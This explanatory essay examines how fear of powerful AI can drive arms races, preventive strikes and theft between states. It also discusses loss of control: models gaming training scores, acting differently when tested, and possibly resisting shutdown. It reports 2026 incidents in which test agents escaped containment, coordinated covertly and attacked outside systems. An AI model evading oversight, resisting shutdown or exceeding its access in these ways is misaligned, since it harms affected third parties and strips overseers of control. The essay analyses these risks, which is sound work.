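# How fear of a powerful AI system can drive arms races, preventive attack and the failure of cooperation

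## What is feared about a powerful AI system, and by whom?

States may fear that a rival will control a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system, or that nobody will be able to control it. Either fear can lead a government to race for the system, seek an agreement about it, or try to wreck or steal it. Scholars of international relations have long studied such choices about warships and nuclear missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that their work on AI has mostly concerned narrow systems, which handle one kind of task. The stronger fears concern systems that could do nearly any mental work.

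### AGI, superintelligence and the jump between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. No agreed test for it exists. The American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's policy centre Perry World House let each contributor choose a definition when they commissioned the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Most of the definitions describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

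Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since become much earlier, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few thinking it is already here.

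Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI can do AI research. A better system speeds up the work on its successor, which speeds up the work on the next one. AI can also speed up its own development by improving chip design and manufacturing, and by making better products that attract more investment. Software is also easy to copy, so a company with one artificial researcher could soon have a great many. This runaway process is usually called an intelligence explosion. More than half of the 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

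Sceptics answer that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement, production and everyday use, and that physical resources limit the pace. AI agents already do much of the engineering on new AI, so the first round of AI improving AI is visible, but nobody has yet shown whether each round will come faster than the last.

The dispute matters to states because a fast jump would turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one country is seven months ahead, and its progress speeds up tenfold on the day it reaches AGI. By the time the follower reaches AGI, the leader has done work that would have taken almost six years at the old pace, compared with seven months' worth if there had been no speed-up. A gap that large might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

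Several analysts doubt that AGI would bring such dominance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state would first have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might sometimes fail. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, an attacker would have to defeat decoys, random movements and computers with no network connection, all without a realistic rehearsal. Others think spies would soon erase any advantage.

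These are good reasons to think the danger of domination is smaller than those who warn of it most loudly suppose. They do less to remove the fear, however. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

### Three fears

The most familiar fear is that a rival state will control a powerful AI that works exactly as its makers intend. This fear is common in American politics. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Analysts disagree about whether China is also racing to reach AGI first.

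Another fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The worry starts with training, where developers reward a model for behaviour that scores well. The score only approximates what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to raise it. Developers can also see what a model does far more easily than why it does it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Current models can often detect when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

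None of this requires malice or consciousness. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal could have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

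The remaining fear is between the system and the people who built it. Humans might worry that the AI will soon be too strong to stop, and the AI might predict that they will shut it down while they still can. Rendall and colleagues argue that each would then have some reason to move first, even if both would rather cooperate. The AI "fears" a shutdown in this sense if it predicts one and plans around it, whether or not it feels anything.

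Fear that a rival will control a powerful AI system and fear that no one will be able to control it call for different policies. A government that fears only its rival should try to build the system first, guard its secrets and slow the other side down. For a government that fears loss of control, building first does not remove the danger, because a system that escapes from a friendly laboratory may be just as dangerous as one that escapes from a hostile one. That government has reason to slow development everywhere, including at home, and even to give its rival methods for keeping AI safe, which would look absurd to a government that feared only the rival.

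CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A successful theft would restore the balance if the danger is Chinese dominance, but if the danger is a system that its makers cannot control, the theft would create a second one, in the hands of people who understand it less well.

Most governments will feel both fears at once, and the balance between them will shift with the news. The two fears conflict, because hurrying to beat a rival leaves less time to make the system safe.

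### The vocabulary of conflict

A security dilemma arises when steps one side takes for its own safety make another side less safe. For example, one country might build larger data centres to avoid falling behind. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are meant for defence or domination, so it builds more of its own. If the two countries keep responding to each other in this way, the result is called a spiral. AI is a difficult case because rivals cannot count capability the way they count planes or missiles, and the tests they use instead are often wrong.

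An attack may be preventive or preemptive. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state bombs a data centre that might produce superintelligence in three years. A preemptive attack tries to get ahead of an assault that the attacker expects very soon, as when a state hits missile sites because it believes a launch is hours away.

Destruction means disabling a feared AI project or system, by covert sabotage or force. Capture means taking the system or its methods for oneself, by theft, copying or seizure. Both ideas appear in policy advice. Besides its advice on theft, CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In the same list, it recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing.

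### Two games

Game theory can help analyse whether two frightened states can show restraint. In the games below, states A and B each choose either to restrain their AI programmes or to race. Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first and B's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

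If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain more by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating that is large and likely enough to deter it.

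The trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, changes one thing. Each state now likes shared restraint better than racing alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If both expect restraint, neither has any reason to break it, and if both expect a race, they race. Both outcomes are stable. A's choice depends on *p*, the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. With these numbers, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

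That threshold rises with the size of the fear. If A comes to believe that restraining while B races would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 92% sure that B will restrain before it does so itself. A state that sincerely prefers peace can therefore still race against a rival that also prefers it. Better information can produce cooperation in this game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, so verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement, is especially valuable here.

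Which table fits AI depends largely on which fear is strongest. A leader who most wants sole possession of superintelligence will rank the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma. A leader who thinks the winner of a race could lose control of what it built may rank them as in the trust dilemma.

### The contest in late 2026

American AI companies lead Chinese ones by roughly half a year on most broad measures. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had examined at that point. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)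 found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December. In hacking skill, it matched an Anthropic model that was only four months old.

The gap between the top American and Chinese models may be narrowing. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed.

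Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, shows how much comparisons between Chinese and American models depend on the test. It beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website, and the shock prompted the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment published a week after the release, tested only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that required a working exploit of a web browser's code, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so on about 20. The hacking results are more informative for a government worried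 about sabotage or war, though they cover only one field. All these comparisons also leave out anything either side is keeping secret.

Washington is trying to widen the gap. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. American AI companies have also made distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say both measures are having an effect. Z.ai's next flagship may slip into 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and says its design matches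 systems three or four times the size.

Loss of control also became less hypothetical during 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a hacking test had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some observers saw a "warning shot". The research institute METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that some 1,200 traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's own technical report, which said the company had missed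 or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

Anthropic made a similar admission. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that some of the company's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security testing, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet. By late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

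These episodes fall short of loss of control in the full sense. The attack on Hugging Face ended, and OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done. But the agents acted against their makers' wishes, in large numbers and for days, at a company with strong reason to prevent it. Officials in the United States and China were paying attention. In mid-September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as voicing concern about AI's dangers even as China closed in on the American lead.

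## Why might destroying or capturing the system look like the only options?

A government that fears a rival's AI has several peaceful ways to respond. It can bargain over how the rival will use the system, try to catch up, build defences, or seek an agreement that limits both sides. Sabotage and theft look necessary only to a government that expects all of these to fail. It might come to expect that by accepting five premises:

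1. The system will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The advantage will come fast.
3. Nobody will be able to reverse it.
4. Nobody can check or trust the rival's promises.
5. Waiting will close the chance to act.

If all five are true, the government's only alternatives to submission seem to be destroying the system or capturing it. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* weighs a similar argument from the viewpoint of China watching an American project, which fits the present because American companies lead in AI.

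### Would the advantage be decisive?

States often fall behind in military technology without attacking their rivals. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence is different. A country can lag in stealth or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance, but the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. If so, the losing country's defences would not hold, and it would have little left to bargain with.

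Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a state's only options are to destroy or capture the system. Delaney considers a speculative plan in which tiny AI-guided drones set off small explosions to block an enemy's missile launchers. Even that would probably leave some warheads ready to fire, perhaps dozens, and a state that can still destroy several of its enemy's cities can bargain.

Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. With a decisive advantage, a country could defeat any rival but might suffer heavy losses. A war could pull resources out of a booming economy, end profitable trade and put some of its own cities at risk. A country in that position might prefer to leave its rival alone.

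Defence becomes worthwhile again if the advantage is less than decisive. The RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. It depends on those defences keeping up with whatever the enemy builds.

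### Would there be time to catch up?

A state that is behind can catch up if it has years to do so, but an intelligence explosion could leave it too little time. Delaney points out that the size of the gap is what matters. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, it makes little difference that the United States reaches superintelligence a week earlier.

The case for attack needs a jump in capability that is too quick for the follower to match, since otherwise the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. But the jump must also be slow enough for the follower's spies to detect and its leaders to act on before it is too late. Delaney thinks a rise over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

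Even with good spying, a state might misjudge what a rival's AI research will lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could know exactly what an American laboratory was doing and still misjudge the outcome.

A sudden advantage could also be temporary. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate what the leader builds. It gives the example of America's nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. On this view, a state that falls behind can recover. Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only two to three months, although British and American government testers have estimated four to eight.

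A weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building its bomb. But a country with superintelligence might use it to disrupt its rivals' AI projects, as Delaney suggests, and so keep its monopoly. Those rivals could not then count on catching up, even if the technology were easy to copy.

### Could the two sides make a deal?

Inspectors might be able to confirm that a rival is respecting a limit on AI development today, but not that it will behave well once it is too strong for anyone to punish. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal after it grows stronger. Delaney thinks China would have particular reason for distrust, since the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that it saw as challenging its core interests.

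Delaney suggests a technical remedy in which the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build another AI without that rule. But Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would need a way to check that the rule was there and that nobody could remove it.

Some deals require less trust. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to study a technology race that creates risks for everyone. In their bargain, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This pact can be self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But if the rewards for coming first are high, it works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a follower that is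 close behind would rather try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

American policy discourages sharing AI discoveries with China. CNAS advises Washington to make sure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development, which would rule out many of the discoveries a leader might offer. It also recommends talks, and notes that the prospects for them improved in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for more discussions. This is far from an agreement, but it gives both governments something to try before using force.

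### Is the chance to act about to pass?

A government could accept everything so far and still wait for better information, but it will be reluctant to wait if it thinks the target will soon be out of reach. The rival might, for example, put its computing in hardened underground sites or spread the training of a model across many places. A finished system might also help defend itself.

No obvious event marks the last moment to act. Delaney describes how a leading state could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. A rival that was behind might then wait too long out of caution, or nervously attack a project that was never going to succeed.

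Waiting is safer for a government that can see how far its rival has progressed. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Good tracking could prevent a needless attack, but it would also help an attacker choose when and where to strike.

### Is the argument strong enough to justify an attack?

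The five premises are less likely to be true together than separately. If a government gives each one an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The real figure could be higher because the premises are linked. A faster jump, for example, would probably be harder to reverse. A government that fears for its survival might be willing to act on a one-in-three chance.

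Even if every premise is true, an attack might not help, because the premises show only that the peaceful options might fail. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking AI training runs and data centres, through covert sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of the United States. The milder attacks might not stop the project, and the harsher ones could start a nuclear war. A government therefore has to compare an attack it could actually carry out with the least bad peaceful option, which may be poor but still better than war.

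The argument also changes if the main fear is loss of control, because the system itself would then gain the decisive advantage and both governments could lose everything. The sincerity of the rival's promises would matter less, since good intentions do not make a system controllable. Destroying the system might still make sense, but capturing it would not remove the danger.

### Planning for a Chinese lead

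Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's August 2026 report on AGI. Stokes does not try to predict whether or when AGI will arrive. The analysis starts from a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and follows the choices facing Washington and Beijing through four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
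3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have AGI.

Rival states are likely to be most tempted to use force when one of them is about to reach AGI or has just reached it alone. Before then, the danger is distant and the right target is unclear. Once both states have AGI, an attack can no longer prevent the rival from getting it. But Stokes warns that these phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. A government might then attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI when the rival already has it.

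Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough even though the United States leads now, and points to China's progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. The proposed scenario exercise would prepare American officials for that surprise by having them consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including preventive strikes before China had AGI. Stokes wants the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. The agencies would also have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and judge the risk of a general war.

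Stokes considers bombing more dangerous than hacking. A state that was behind might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating a site or by cyberattack, and the cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to passages from the report quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Conventional munitions would be enough to bomb a data centre, but Stokes warns that doing so would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

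The proposal was less aggressive than the headlines suggested. On intervention, CNAS recommends only an exercise, which could end with officials deciding against force. Critics still objected to putting strikes on the list at all. William Hartung, who studies arms issues for the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, said that bombing Chinese data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". Data centres are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but a strike on China would hit the home territory of a nuclear power.

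Stokes also defends the advice to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, arguing that China's alleged history of stealing American intellectual property would justify this legally and morally. But for decades the US government has not been organised to spy for technological secrets, so it would need to start preparing long before there was anything to steal.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with Stokes's doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance. AGI would need to perform specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Stokes examines how it might change the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control and political upheaval, and finds possible limits to each. If those limits are real, the case for bombing is weak. Planning an attack may still be sensible in case they are not, and officials could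 learn from it how badly an attack might go. But Chinese officials can also read the recommendations and prepare for an American attack.

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players face a similar crisis that threatens American national or economic security, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted more aggressive responses. Players do not face the consequences of a war they recommend, so this is only modest evidence about a real crisis. But it suggests that a president's advisers could split over the use of force because they disagree about what AGI can do, even if they are equally willing to take risks.

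### How capture differs from destruction

Destroying the system leaves nobody with it, while stealing it usually leaves two holders, because copying a model does not remove the original. The thief could also wreck the original after copying it and become the only holder.

| Action | Who has the system afterwards | Effect on the danger of a rival's dominance | Effect on the danger of loss of control |
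|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | Nobody, until someone rebuilds it | Delays it | Delays it |
| Copy it | Both states | Reduces it | Increases it |
| Copy it and destroy the original | The thief | Makes the thief the likely dominant power | Moves it to another country |

Destroying the system delays a rival, but the length of the delay depends on what survives. If the rival's researchers and methods are intact, it can start again as soon as it has enough computers. Delaney counts a sabotage campaign as meaningful if it causes a delay of at least six months, which may be long enough to negotiate but not to solve the underlying problem.

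A stolen copy is useful only to a state that can run it, which takes many chips as well as the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if it had the same models. A copy also goes out of date if the owner keeps improving its system, so the thief may have to keep stealing new versions.

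Theft could nevertheless prevent a war. Delaney reasons that if China expects to go on stealing American models well into an intelligence explosion, it may never fall far behind and so may never need to attack. Better security protects American laboratories from criminals and spies, but it also closes off a way for China to keep up without using force.

Some in Washington say that China has relied on capture for years. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* alleges that Chinese developers stayed in the race by stealing American technology and using distillation to make imitation models, with help from the Communist Party's security services. The institute is an advocacy group, and its accusation combines acts with different consequences. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, while distillation produces a different model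 that imitates some of the original's abilities, without a break-in at the laboratory.

The victim of a theft may also mistake it for the start of an attack. A spy who can reach a model to copy it may be able to corrupt it too. If engineers find an intruder in their network, they may not know whether the intruder came to copy the model or to corrupt it, and their government may assume it was to corrupt it.

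### When a government takes control at home

A government may also take control of AI that its own companies have built. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safety features for a scenario in which the US government centralises AGI development under its direct control. Such a takeover changes who decides how to use the system but, unlike foreign theft, does not put it in a second country. A rival might still find this alarming, because a government can turn a commercial system to military use more easily when it runs the project itself.

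The United States took a much smaller step on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The restriction applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

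The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's description, which said the order cited "national security authorities". The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department did so after Anthropic added more safeguards, and that the company said access would return the next day.

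The order restricted who could receive or use the models, but it did not seize them or put officials in charge of the company. Even so, a single letter took two of the world's most advanced models out of public use for more than two weeks. China could not legally have done the same because it has no such authority over an American company. If Beijing wanted to stop an American system that it feared, it would have to persuade Washington to act or find a way to interfere from outside.

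## How does fear turn defensive steps into an arms race?

For a government that fears a rival's AI, speeding up its own is easier than sabotage or theft, which few governments would try first. The government may sincerely see speeding up as self-defence, but its rival cannot be sure of that and so has reason to speed up as well.

### The security dilemma

John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) gave this problem its name. Herz traced it to the lack of any authority above the competing groups. Each group has to gather power to protect itself, but none ever feels entirely safe, so they keep competing even if safety is all they want.

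Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few measures like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also seize German colonies and trade. The British saw only the danger that a German fleet posed to them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

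A British army memorandum from 1903 shows how one-sided this thinking can be. It considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage". If both did, they would spend a lot of money and end up where they started, which was still better for Britain than a Russian railway alone. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

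How strongly a state reacts depends mainly on what would happen if it trusted its rival and was wrong. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely live with a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Analysts disagree in much the same way over whether AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

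### Is the rival frightened or aggressive?

A government that sees its rival arming can respond with threats or reassurance, and the wrong choice can make matters worse. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on an earlier book by Jervis, set out two models of this. In the spiral model, a government mistakes a frightened rival for an aggressive one and threatens it, so the rival becomes more frightened and arms further. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to an aggressive rival that it believes is frightened, and the rival concludes that it can safely demand more.

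Spirals arise because leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume, mistakenly, that the rival knows it too. If the rival then objects to their weapons, they take the objection as a sign of guilt. Jervis found an example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. One senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO would have seemed to confirm that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

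Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Its leaders believed that needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, so they tended to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy might have worked well with a Germany that only wanted security.

Charles Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) applies the distinction between greedy and insecure states to current American policy. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military strength and showing resolve. Dealing with an insecure state is less simple, because the same measures may feed the fear that is making it arm. A large AI programme is hard to interpret because we would expect one from either kind of state.

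### Four possible worlds

The security dilemma is worse at some times than at others. Jervis argues that its severity depends on two things. One is whether attack is easier than defence. The other is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Combining them gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis gives both sides reason to strike first | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can be safe at the same time if their demands are reasonable |
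| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

The relative cost of attack and defence affects whether an arms race slows or escalates. If a state can cancel out a dollar of its rival's offensive forces with 50 cents of defences, it answers the rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller still, and both soon stop. If it needs two dollars of defences to cancel out each dollar of offensive forces, each step may be larger than the last.

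Leaders respond to the situation they think they are in. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but most leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, and could see little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They therefore behaved as if they were in the doubly dangerous world. Jervis thinks that if they had understood their weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence, and would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

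Nuclear weapons have an effect similar to that of a strong defence. No country can block a large missile attack, but the attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. Missiles on submarines are especially stabilising because they are poorly suited to sinking other submarines, so one side can build more of them without endangering the other side's submarines.

### Where does AI belong?

There is a case for putting AI in each of the four worlds.

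The case for the doubly dangerous world starts with AI systems that can serve both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and a satellite photograph of a data centre will not show which it is doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up its development for attack. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument about hacking, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness, many organisations neglect even basic security, and an automated attack could succeed before any human can respond. At the extreme, Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence leak-proof,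 either of which would undermine nuclear deterrence.

If nuclear deterrence survives, AI better fits a world where offensive and defensive preparations look alike but defence has the advantage. Attackers might still win on computer networks, but if Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China could safely invade the other. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis, much as in 1914.

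AI could move to the bottom row of the table if states found a way to separate its peaceful uses from its military ones. The essays by Kreps and colleagues include a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would do this. Some measures are already fairly easy to recognise as defensive, such as better protection for power grids or research into keeping AI under human control. Even then, states would still be in danger if attack kept its advantage, but they would have some warning. Jervis's argument for this warning assumes that offensive weapons take a fair time to acquire and are hard to disguise. That was true of battleships, but a government could turn a civilian AI model to military work much faster, and in secret.

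The doubly stable world would also require AI to favour defenders. Many writers want to steer development that way, but Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether and how this is possible. For now this is a goal, and the evidence fits the top row much better. Which column is right probably depends on the kind of attack. The doubly dangerous world plausibly describes hacking and biological weapons, while the survival of a nuclear-armed state still looks easier to defend.

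Some scholars doubt that such classifications are very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including the cost of attacking, the damage an attack does and how vulnerable the victim is. It recommends asking how AI will shift the balance, and how to push it towards defence, instead of trying to decide which side is ahead.

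In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Sebastian Rosato (2026) objects more fundamentally that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it nearly always leads them to compete, whatever the state of military technology. If so, making AI more defensive might make competition less dangerous but would not end it. Jervis's theory also does not easily explain how the powers in its best example, Europe before 1914, got through several crises without a war.

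### Richardson's equations

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race as two states reacting continuously to each other. If *x* is the first state's level of arms and *y* is the second's, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a state is adding arms. On the right are three influences on that speed:

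- *k* is the response to the rival's arms. A more fearful state has a higher *k*.
- *a* is the drag from the cost and burden of the state's own arms.
- *g* is the state's standing grievance or ambition, which would lead it to arm even if its rival had nothing.

Suppose *a* = 2 and *g* = 3 for both states. Any gap between the two states' levels shrinks over time, so *x* can stand for both, and the speed of the build-up becomes (*k* − 2)*x* + 3. If *k* is less than 2, the build-up stops at *x* = 3/(2 − *k*), where this speed is zero.

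| Response to the rival's arms (*k*) | Level at which each state settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 15 |
| 1.9 | 30 |
| 2 or more | No limit |

The states in the bottom row react more strongly to each other than those in the top row, but they are no more ambitious. A state with no rival to react to would settle at 1.5. When *k* = 1, each addition by one side eventually leads the other to add half as much, so the reactions die away and the level only doubles, to 3. When *k* = 1.8, each reaction is nine-tenths the size of the one before, and the level rises tenfold, to 15. When *k* = 2, the reactions never shrink, so the level keeps rising.

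Halving the states' grievances, so that *g* falls from 3 to 1.5, also halves the final level of arms when *k* is below 2. When *k* is 2 or more, it slows the race, but arms still grow without limit. To stop that growth, the states would have to become less sensitive to each other's arms or find their own more burdensome.

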